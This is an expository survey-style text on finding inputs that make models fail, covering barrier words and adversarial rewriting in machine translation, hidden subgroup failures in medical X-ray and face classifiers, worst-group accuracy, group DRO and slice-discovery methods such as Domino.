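At position A, three edits beat 0.20, and their average is (0.22 + 0.30 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.29. At position B, five edits do harm and one lucky edit scores 0.40. The formula ranks B as the more likely barrier because it doesn't account for how many edits help. Averaging the gains over all six edits, with unhelpful edits counted as zero, could instead rank A first, with 0.045 against 0.033 for B.

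### Choosing which edits to try

Each translation takes time, and a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of words, so the full procedure is too slow for more than a few sentences. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a small sample of edits for each position.

Uniform sampling picks the edits at random. This is simple, but many of the edits it picks make the translation worse and so add nothing to the average.

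Stratified sampling starts with a larger random set, such as 500 edits. For each one, the program calculates the probability that the model assigns to the reference translation, given the edited sentence. This is much quicker than producing a new translation. The program then translates only the edited sentences with the highest probabilities.

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. Gradient-aware sampling calculates how a word's numbers should change to make the reference translation more probable, and moves them one step in that direction. It then samples replacement words, favouring those whose numbers are most similar to the result.

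To check these shortcuts, the researchers ran the full search on 50 sentences and compared its lists of the riskiest words with those from the shortcuts. All three methods were about equally accurate. With more than 100 translations per position, their lists shared about 85% of their words with the full search's lists. Stratified sampling gave the most consistent rankings over 25 repetitions, so they used it for everything else, translating 100 of the 500 edits at each position. Finding the barriers in 1,000 sentences took about 16 hours.

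The 85% figure shows that the shortcut is a good substitute for the full search on those 50 sentences, but it does not measure whether the words at the top of the list actually spoil the translation.

### Barriers in Chinese and English

The barrier words belonged to every part of speech, in roughly the same proportions as words in general. Punctuation differed most, making up 15.2% of the five riskiest words in the Chinese sentences but 11.4% of all words, and the pattern was similar in English. Nouns were slightly less common among the barriers than elsewhere. When people look for hard inputs themselves, they find rather different ones. The *Last Translation Benchmark* consists largely of words with several meanings, metaphors, cultural references and regional usage.

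Earlier research had suggested that rare words, or words with many possible translations, cause most translation problems. Li and colleagues ranked the words of each Chinese sentence by rarity and compared the top ten with the ten words most likely to be barriers. The lists shared 40.2% of their words, compared with 40.8% for random lists. Ranking words by their number of possible translations gave an overlap of 42.8%. Even random lists overlap this much because two lists of ten drawn from a 25-word sentence share four words on average.

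The same word could also be a barrier in one sentence and harmless in another. Among words that appeared in more than ten sentences, very few were barriers in even 40% of them. A developer therefore can't make a general list of troublesome words and check new sentences against it.

The three networks had mostly different barriers. For Chinese–English translation, the top-ten lists of any two networks shared about 44% to 46% of their words, only 3 to 5 percentage points more than random lists would. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that each design has its own weaknesses, and suggested combining several networks.

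The researchers also tried using the barriers to improve translation. A translation system normally produces several candidate translations of a sentence, but these tend to be nearly identical. The researchers instead edited the barrier words at random and translated each edited sentence once. When they chose the best candidate in each set by comparison with the reference translation, the edited sentences gave a BLEU score 3.38 points higher than the usual candidates (42.78 against 39.40). For English–Chinese the gain was 5.17 points.

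Those gains are an upper limit, because a system in ordinary use has no reference translation with which to pick the best candidate. The experiment also didn't compare these edits with edits to randomly chosen words. Guerreiro and colleagues got better translations by switching off random parts of a network and choosing among the results, so almost any disturbance that produces more varied candidates might help.

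### How far to trust the detected words

When a word in the source sentence is changed, the reference translation often needs to change too. If the system translates *gēnjù* correctly, its output should no longer match the reference at that point. BLEU will still rise if the rest of the sentence improves enough, but some edits that help the model will look useless. Other edits may gain matches with the reference because the system ignores the new word. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, also replace individual words, and they rule out BLEU because the edited texts have no reference translations.

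Noise is probably a bigger problem. According to *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020), inserting the German word *sehr* ("very") into a sentence can change unrelated parts of its translation. Trivial edits like this exposed such instability in 26% of the sentence variations for recurrent networks and 19% for transformers. Some of these changes will bring a translation closer to its reference by chance, and the risk formula counts only those.

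Suppose the edits at one position give scores that are normally distributed around the original 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. About half will beat 0.20 by luck, and those will average about 0.24. If the standard deviation at another position is 0.10, the risk there will be about 0.28. Neither word lowers the translation's quality on average, but the formula ranks the less stable position as the more likely barrier. Repeating the procedure wouldn't expose the mistake, because that position would get a high risk every time.

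Noise could also explain why the three networks had such different barriers. Li and colleagues could have checked this by training one network several times with different seeds. If the barriers differed as much between two copies of the same network as between two different designs, the design wouldn't be the cause.

Most importantly, the researchers did not ask people whether the detected words had spoiled the translations. The ideal definition depends on human judgement, but they tested the computable version only against itself and other automatic measures. They showed that changing one word can greatly improve a translation, but their evidence that the lists pick out the right words is much weaker.

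### Predicting difficulty from the source text

Later researchers mostly moved from single words to whole texts. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) define a text's difficulty for a given system and target language as the quality score of that system's translation. If people rate the translations of two texts at 60 and 90 out of 100, the first text is harder. The task is to predict this score from the source text alone.

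They tested predictors on texts from the 2024 WMT competition. People had already rated 11 to 16 translations of each text, depending on the language pair. For each system, they calculated Kendall's tau between the predicted and actual order of difficulty, then averaged the results. The third column below converts tau into the approximate share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

| Predictor | Average tau | Pairs in the right order |
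|---|---|---|
| Word rarity | −0.040 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.080 | 54% |
| Complexity of sentence structure | 0.080 | 54% |
| Text length | 0.121 | 56% |
| Other systems' translations, scored automatically | 0.177 | 59% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 59% |
| Average human score for the text | 0.224 | 61% |

Word rarity didn't help predict difficulty here either, and the number of words in a text predicted it better than GPT-4o's estimate of how skilled a translator would need to be. The best predictor, Sentinel-src-24, is a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict a translation's rating from the source text alone. Researchers built its first version to learn spurious links between a text's features and its translations' scores, and those links turned out to help predict difficulty.

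The last row uses the human ratings themselves, averaged over all systems and target languages, so it isn't a real predictor. It still puts only about 61% of pairs in the right order for a particular system. Averaging separately for each target language raises tau to 0.301, or about 65% of pairs in the right order. The remaining disagreement must come from differences between systems and from inconsistent ratings. Even the best program that sees only the source text therefore can't predict very well where a particular system will fail.

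Difficulty also differed somewhat between people and machines. The tau between a human translator's scores and a system's was 0.109 to 0.137, compared with 0.151 to 0.221 between pairs of systems.

A weak predictor can still be useful for choosing a harder test set. On the full set of texts, translations had an average human score of 84.4. On the quarter that Sentinel-src-24 predicted to be hardest, the average was 79.1, and the share of perfect translations fell from about 21% to 12%. Choosing the longest texts lowered the average only to 82.7, while the best possible choice, based on the human ratings, would have lowered it to 74.9. Sentinel-src-24 achieved a little over half of the possible reduction, partly by favouring long texts (the correlation between length and predicted difficulty was 0.66). But it also picked short ones, such as "City get a nice easy draw at home."

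Rare language may matter more in specialised collections. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested translation from Pali into English and ranked passages by how rare or unformulaic their language was. Reviewing the top 20% would have caught an estimated 48.7% of the major errors, compared with 20% for a random choice. But once a strong LLM judge had scored the actual translations, adding the rarity score made the ranking worse. An editor can use rarity to decide where to look first, but not to tell whether a particular translation is wrong.

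### Searching the web for hard topics

An automatic search can also test the systems directly instead of relying on a prediction. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) starts with five broad subjects, such as business and law, and uses a language model to divide them repeatedly into about 3,000 narrow topics. To test a topic, the program finds a short English text about it on the web and has three systems translate it into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the translations out of 100, and the text's difficulty is 100 minus the average score.

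Testing 25 texts on every topic would take about 75,000 rounds. The researchers instead treated the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The program tried a new topic 70% of the time. Otherwise, it took another text from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, up to 25 texts per topic. After 4,500 rounds, or 6% of the full number, the ten topics it had found were almost as difficult as the hardest ten in the collection.

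The hardest topic was the difference between prisons and jails, with a difficulty of 39.5. Many languages use the same word for both. Leasehold estates came second, at 29.6. On the same measure, the news texts in the 2024 WMT test set scored 6.4, and the hardest part of the 2025 set scored only 17.3, even though its texts were about five times as long. The topics that are hard for models aren't always the ones people would expect. Xu and colleagues mention that a model may do well on the theory of Baroque music and badly on concrete masonry.

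The search also shows that the highest of many noisy scores can be misleading. When the program chose topics at random for 6,000 rounds, most topics had only one or two texts. The ten that looked hardest had an average difficulty of 35.8 in the search but only 16.6 when the researchers measured them properly. The bandit method avoids this problem because it keeps testing any topic that looks difficult, so a topic with one unusually hard text soon drops down the list. Its ten hardest topics averaged 24.0 both in the search and when measured properly. Li and colleagues' risk formula lacks this correction because it discards the edits that would show an improvement was a fluke.

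More testing doesn't correct errors in the score. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues guided the search with the learned metric MetricX instead of the LLM judge. Between 2,000 and 10,000 rounds, difficulty rose from 17.3 to 19.9 according to MetricX but fell from 6.5 to 5.6 according to the judge. The program was evidently finding texts that MetricX scored badly rather than texts that were harder to translate. When the judge guided the search, both measures rose, which is better evidence that the topics are hard.

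However, no human raters checked the topics, and two automatic scores can miss the same errors. LLM judges often missed fluent, hard-to-notice errors on the Last Translation Benchmark, so a search that depends on an LLM judge will tend to miss topics where the errors are of this kind.

### Rewriting texts to make them harder

Naturally occurring texts that are hard to translate are scarce, so some researchers make their own. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MT-breaker, a method in which a language model edits a text, receives a translation system's output for the new version, and edits the text again. After ten rounds, MT-breaker keeps the version with the worst translation. The researchers based the method on interviews with seven specialists, most of whom looked for weaknesses in the same way.

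Starting from 100 WMT texts, MT-breaker lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average automatic quality score from 89 to 77. When the language model could write the text from scratch, the score fell to 57. But the naturalness rating also fell, from 93 to 30, and professional translators marked some of the texts as untranslatable.

The edited texts were hardest for the system that MT-breaker had targeted. Those aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the score of its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, only from 90 to 83. A test set made this way would therefore be unfair to the targeted system. The system's developers can still use the test set to find weaknesses, or compare how badly two systems do when MT-breaker targets each separately.

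Kalikman and colleagues reverse the idea behind Li and colleagues' gradient-aware sampling. Their program calculates which replacement words would make Sentinel predict a worse translation, while other parts are meant to keep the English fluent. The more aggressive of their two versions turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

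That version lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.82 on xCOMET, a learned metric that runs from 0 to 1. Human ratings of translation quality fell less, from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, with overlapping 95% intervals. Ratings of the English fell much more, from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammar and from 4.4 to 2.8 for plausibility. At least some of the added difficulty probably comes from bad English, and results on bad English are of little use for predicting how a system will handle ordinary text.

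Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, got a better balance by training a language model to do the rewriting. They rewarded it for lowering the quality of two systems' translations, as estimated by COMET, and for keeping the text grammatical and close to the original in meaning. Ten native German speakers rated German translations of 50 texts and of their rewritten versions. Average translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, while the English texts' scores fell by less than 3 points for grammar and about 7 for naturalness. The training had used only Italian translations, so the added difficulty carried over to German.

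The researchers also trained a version under the same conditions on grammar and meaning, but rewarded it only for lowering Sentinel's prediction. Sentinel's scores fell as intended, but COMET scored translations of the new texts slightly higher than translations of the originals (0.66 against 0.63). A predictor that ranks ordinary texts fairly well can evidently be unreliable on texts that a program writes to lower its predictions.

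Even the rewards based on actual translations stopped working if training went on too long. The model began to reuse whatever phrases had lowered the scores before, and by step 3,500 its rewritten texts contained "high high" 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues used the version from step 2,000, although later versions mostly continued to lower the translation scores.

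## Subgroups on which an accurate model fails

Li and colleagues couldn't list words that always cause errors, because a word that spoiled one translation was usually harmless in the next. The failures of image classifiers often follow a clearer pattern. A model may repeatedly make mistakes on one kind of patient or photograph, and a tester who knows which kind can measure the model's accuracy on that subgroup.

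One common cause is a shortage of training examples. Training lowers the model's average error over all its examples, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of them has only about 1% of the influence. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same effect in language models. On average, a fact's influence during training is proportional to how often it occurs in the training text, and more common material can overwrite the little the model has learned about a rare fact.

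Another cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in most of the data but not in the subgroup. If most wolves in a set of photographs are on snow and most dogs are on grass, a model can do well by using the background. It will then classify a dog on snow as a wolf. Collecting more photographs won't fix this if the new ones have the same mix of animals and backgrounds. The two causes often occur together, because a shortcut helps a model little unless the examples that contradict it are rare.

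### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The labels in medical datasets are usually coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the middle of the lung or near its edge. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain subgroups the labels don't distinguish. They looked for such subgroups in three sets of X-rays.

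For two of the sets, a radiologist sorted the images into more detailed categories. One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" fractures (through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Rarity can't fully explain the lower rates, because the model detected 95.7% of an even rarer type with 29 cases.

The other set, MURA, contains limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their model had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. They thought this gap was unlikely to matter to patients, since degenerative disease is rarely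 urgent or unexpected.

The gap was more worrying in the third set, CXR14, which has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. While reviewing an existing model's mistakes, the radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain.

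The model's AUC for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for cases with a drain and 60% of the time for cases without one.

A chest drain is evidence that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated and were in much less danger. An automatic warning could most help undiagnosed patients, who have no drain and whose collapsed lung can be fatal within hours if untreated.

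A later dataset shows how accurate a model could be using this shortcut alone. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. A chest tube was visible in 1,753 of the 2,379 images with a pneumothorax and in 266 of the 2,379 without. A program that reported a pneumothorax whenever a tube was visible, and only then, would be right on 81% of the images but would miss every pneumothorax without a visible tube.

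### Error rates by skin type and sex

Burnell and colleagues took their example of a face-classifying program from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. Two existing test sets consisted mainly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist supplied the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru divided into lighter and darker.

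| Error rate | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The problem would have been less visible on IJB-A, an older US government benchmark, because only 4.4% of the people in it were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix and the same error rate in each group, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

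The companies didn't disclose their training data, so the study couldn't establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the full cause, since it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were scarce in the training data.

### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

Newer medical models still rely on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Li, Dapamede and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of eight large pretrained image models, and the best reached an AUC of 0.964 for pneumothorax. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, the classifiers found 84% to 97% when a chest tube was present, but only 44% to 58% when it wasn't. Retraining the whole model helped two of the eight significantly, raising the share found without a tube from 50% to 72% for MedImageInsight and from 48% to 59% for Ark+.

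The models missed half of the small, untreated cases (those without a tube), which is a serious failure. The researchers describe these results as no better than random guessing, but that would be true only if the models also reported a collapse in about half of the healthy lungs, which is unlikely given their high overall AUC. The group had only 138 images, split over five rounds of testing, so the differences between models are uncertain.

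*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that match images with written descriptions. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax cases had drains, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The sixth was close to random on pneumothorax anyway. The researchers also found gaps between age groups and mostly smaller ones by sex and race, but they had too few Asian patients and too few patients aged 18 to 25 for reliable estimates.

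A model that explains its answers can have the same weakness. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and cited a chest drain as its evidence.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports the largest recent failure, which affects a whole diagnosis. Five small open models answered yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The 6,048 questions covered seven findings, each present in half of its images. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for all 432 images with a pneumothorax, often with a fluent description of a healthy lung. Four different prompts, higher image resolution and a second dataset made little or no difference. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found only 19 of the 432.

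These two models scored 53% and 52% overall, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the average did reveal a problem. MedGemma is a better example of a failure that an average hides. It had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, but found only 38% of the collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67% with an overall accuracy of 62.0%. On the second dataset, Lingshu was right on 80.6% of the images and MedGemma on 71.1%.

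A simple classifier could detect pneumothorax to some extent from the internal values of the two models that always answered "no". The models had therefore picked up relevant information but didn't use it in their answers, so neither a shortcut nor a shortage of examples fully explains their failure.

Gaps between ordinary patient groups tend to be smaller. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared 17 subgroups defined by recorded information, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%, and the share of positive cases the model detected ranged from 39% to 60%. Accuracy on 8 of the 17 subgroups differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining patients.

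Some systems perform well across subgroups. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product that checks whether tubes and catheters are correctly placed. The product detected the three main types with AUCs above 0.99, but its AUC for judging their position ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across subtypes and was lowest for a thin catheter that enters through the arm. The manufacturer's staff took part in the study, and some subtypes had only a few dozen cases.

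Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open language models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. Without a matching figure for common diseases, this result doesn't show whether the models do worse on rare ones.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy reduces all the subgroup scores to the lowest one.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) made the measure popular with a dataset called Waterbirds. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard network learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

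Worst-group accuracy depends on which subgroups the tester names. Dividing the pneumothorax cases by age alone would hide the failure on patients without chest drains inside every age group. Splitting a subgroup can lower worst-group accuracy but never raise it, because a subgroup's accuracy is an average of the accuracies of its parts. A developer can therefore make a model look better by merging small subgroups. Hospitals also may not have recorded the properties that matter, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the available patient data don't always match the clinically relevant failures.

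The measure is also unreliable when subgroups are small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the example of a 5,000-patient test set with 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and only six of those were Hispanic. Statistical methods can improve estimates for small subgroups by using data from related ones. *SureMap* (2024) explains that the plain average for a small subgroup is unbiased but very noisy, while pooling its data with data from other subgroups reduces the noise but usually introduces bias.

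The lowest of many noisy scores is biased downwards, as in the earlier example of a model that was equally accurate on 20 subgroups. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, give a formula for this effect. If *m* subgroups have measured accuracies that vary independently around the same mean *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, the expected minimum is approximately

*μ* − *σ* √(2 ln *m*)

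This somewhat exaggerates the drop, but the drop is real. In the example with 20 subgroups, the true accuracy was 80% and the lowest score averaged about 70%. With 4 subgroups of the same size, the lowest score would average about 74%, and with 400, about 62%. Testers can therefore compare two models' worst-group accuracy only if they use the same subgroups and similar numbers of instances for both.

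Some reported gaps are too large to be due to chance. *CIFA* (2026) divided face datasets into subgroups by combinations of personal traits and features of the image. Overall accuracy was 92% to 99%, while worst-group accuracy was 66% to 91%. The lowest figure was 65.91%, for a model with 92.34% accuracy overall. If that figure is the percentage of the subgroup's faces classified correctly in one test set, the subgroup must have had at least 44 faces, since no smaller number can give that percentage. A model with a true accuracy of 92.34% would do this badly on 44 faces about once in two million tests.

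One way to reduce the noise is to average the accuracies of the three worst subgroups. Mussard and colleagues used this average on validation data to choose between versions of a model. With 64 subgroups, on five of six datasets, the version chosen this way had higher worst-group test accuracy than the version chosen using only the worst subgroup's accuracy, although some of the gains were within the margin of error.

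### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which calculates the average loss for each subgroup and minimises the largest of these averages. To use group DRO, developers must know which subgroup each training example belongs to, though some later methods don't require this.

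With the usual settings, group DRO often made little difference. A large network can memorise its whole training set, so its training loss is close to zero on every subgroup and group DRO has little left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers prevented memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early.

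The table compares standard training, run until the network fitted its training data, with group DRO stopped early. In CelebA the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI it was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a model can guess "contradicts" from words such as "never" without comparing the sentences.

| Dataset | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
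|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 47 points, and average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. A fall from 97.3% to 93.2% means two and a half times as many errors on images with the original mix of backgrounds. The size of the drop depends heavily on the method. When group DRO used the strong penalty instead of early stopping, it reached 84.6% on the worst Waterbirds group, and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

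Simpler methods may work as well as group DRO. Mussard and colleagues tested seven training methods on photographs that a program had redrawn in different artistic styles. Balancing the subgroups, either by discarding examples from the large ones or by showing the model examples from the small ones more often, performed about as well as group DRO on nearly all the datasets.

These methods can also make results worse if the developers choose the wrong subgroups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that some ways of dividing the data improved worst-group accuracy, while others made it lower than with ordinary training.

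### Harder cases and worse labels

A low score on a subgroup doesn't prove that the model has learned less about it. Some X-rays leave the diagnosis uncertain, and even the best possible model will score lower on a subgroup with more of them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs generally won't perform equally well on subgroups whose data differ.

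They propose reweighting the whole test population to resemble the subgroup. Suppose a model reads 95% of clear scans and 70% of blurred scans correctly, and that blurred scans make up 10% of all scans but 50% of older patients' scans. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%. Reweighting the test population so that half the scans are blurred would lower this to 82.5%. If the model's accuracy on older patients is also 82.5%, blurring accounts for the gap. If it is 75%, the remaining 7.5 points need another explanation.

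This method can miss a flaw in the model. If the model does badly on blurred scans only because its training set had too few of them, reweighting would still remove the gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparison can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from data that are hard for any model.

Balancing the test set can also show that testers have blamed the wrong property. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. Men and women had chest drains at different rates, and once the researchers balanced the test set to equalise those rates, the gap in detection was no longer significant. The model was still seriously flawed, mainly because it relied on drains.

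The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether image quality explained the gap. They repeated the analysis on the 437 South African politicians, whose photographs were consistent and of good quality. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 90 people in this subset had lighter skin, but poor photographs evidently don't explain the whole gap.

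Inputs that one model gets wrong aren't impossible if people or other models can handle them. Lingshu, a model built from Qwen2.5-VL, found two-thirds of the collapsed lungs that Qwen2.5-VL missed. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded all images with drains, and both had AUCs above 0.94. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found for cases without drains, because the images came from a different source. But they suggest that a model can learn to recognise a collapsed lung without relying on drains as a shortcut.

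Human results can also show that a subgroup is genuinely harder. In one part of *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, doctors reading without computer assistance found 78.4% of cloudy areas in the lungs when the X-ray also showed a medical device, and 90.2% when it didn't. The computer system found 100% with a device and 96.7% without one.

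Bad labels can make a model appear to fail on a subgroup, or cause it to actually fail. MURA's labels mark only 60% of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, so a model that recognised every case would be scored as wrong on the other 40%. Checking the test labels, or repeating the test with better ones, exposes this problem. In Kale and Bajwa's second dataset, radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, and the same two models missed all 432 cases there too, including the 144 largest.

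Errors in the training labels are different, because the finished model may really miss those patients. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive training images as negative. When a patient's group was hard to identify from the image, performance didn't fall significantly, because the model learned one rule for everybody and most labels were right. The easier the group was to identify, the more performance fell for the mislabelled group.

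The most direct test is to keep the task the same and change only the property that defines the subgroup. Badhe and colleagues cite tests in which language models often failed at reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solved in standardised English. The reasoning was equally difficult in both versions, so its difficulty can't explain the failures.

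## Finding failing subgroups that nobody has labelled

A tester can calculate worst-group accuracy only for subgroups that somebody has named, and there are far too many possible subgroups to name them all. If each instance has *k* yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a patient smokes, the attributes define 2ᵏ combinations. Ten attributes give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. CelebA, the set of celebrity faces, has 40 attributes and about 200,000 images, so nearly all of its trillion or so combinations contain no images. Most useful subgroups, such as "blond men of any age", leave some attributes unspecified. If each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified, ten attributes define 3¹⁰, or 59,049, overlapping subgroups.

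A program can search these combinations if the data include the attributes. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes one called Slice Finder. It starts with subgroups defined by a single attribute and flags those where the model's average loss is significantly and substantially higher than on the rest of the data. It then adds a second attribute to the subgroups it hasn't flagged, and so on. This order favours large subgroups that are easy to describe. In one example, a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 had an average loss of 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

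Images and text rarely come with records of which subgroups they belong to. Nobody had recorded which patients had chest drains until a radiologist noticed the pattern in one model's mistakes. Researchers call the automatic search for failing subgroups, or slices, in such data "slice discovery".

### How Domino forms its groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps: embedding the instances, clustering them and describing the clusters in words.

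Domino first uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. For ordinary photographs, it uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP also embeds text, and it gives a photograph of a snowy road and the words "snowy road" similar embeddings. For chest X-rays, Domino uses a similar network trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports.

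The second step clusters the images using their embeddings, correct labels and the model's predictions. *AIA²* (2026), which describes a more recent method, explains why to combine content with predictions. Clustering on content alone ignores how the model behaves, while clustering on predictions alone groups unrelated inputs.

Domino assumes that each cluster has its own share of the data, its own range of embeddings, and its own frequencies of labels and predictions. It adjusts all of these to make the following sum as large as possible, where *i* runs over the images and *j* over the clusters:

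Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(embeddingᵢ | *j*) × P(labelᵢ | *j*)^γ × P(predictionᵢ | *j*)^γ

The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count in the clustering. A high γ tends to produce clusters that contain one kind of error, though their images may have little in common. With a low γ, the images in a cluster look alike, but the model may make few errors on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10.

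Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the predictions differ most from the labels. Suppose 90% of the X-rays in a cluster show a collapsed lung, but the model predicts one in only 30%. The frequencies differ by 0.6 for both "collapsed" and "not collapsed", and the cluster's score is the sum of these differences, 1.2 out of a possible 2.

In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of misclassified birds would probably be "bird".

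### Tests with planted failures

The researchers needed models with known failures to measure how often Domino succeeds. They built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and planted a failing subgroup in each. They made the subgroup rare in the training data, corrupted some of its labels, or linked the correct answer to another feature so that the model would learn a shortcut. They kept a test only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted subgroup.

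Domino recovered 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the tests with photographs, its top-ranked phrase for a subgroup was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

The 36% may be too low, because a trained model also has failures that nobody planted, and the scoring didn't count those when Domino found them. But the scoring was also lenient because it checked only the ten images that best fitted a cluster, so a cluster could score perfectly while covering a small part of the planted subgroup.

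When the planted failure came from a shortcut, as it did in 706 of the 1,235 tests, simply sorting the images by correct label and prediction worked better on photographs than Domino's clustering. For example, if a model uses snow to recognise wolves, the dogs it misclassifies as wolves will mostly be dogs on snow. Domino's clustering was far better at finding rare or mislabelled subgroups.

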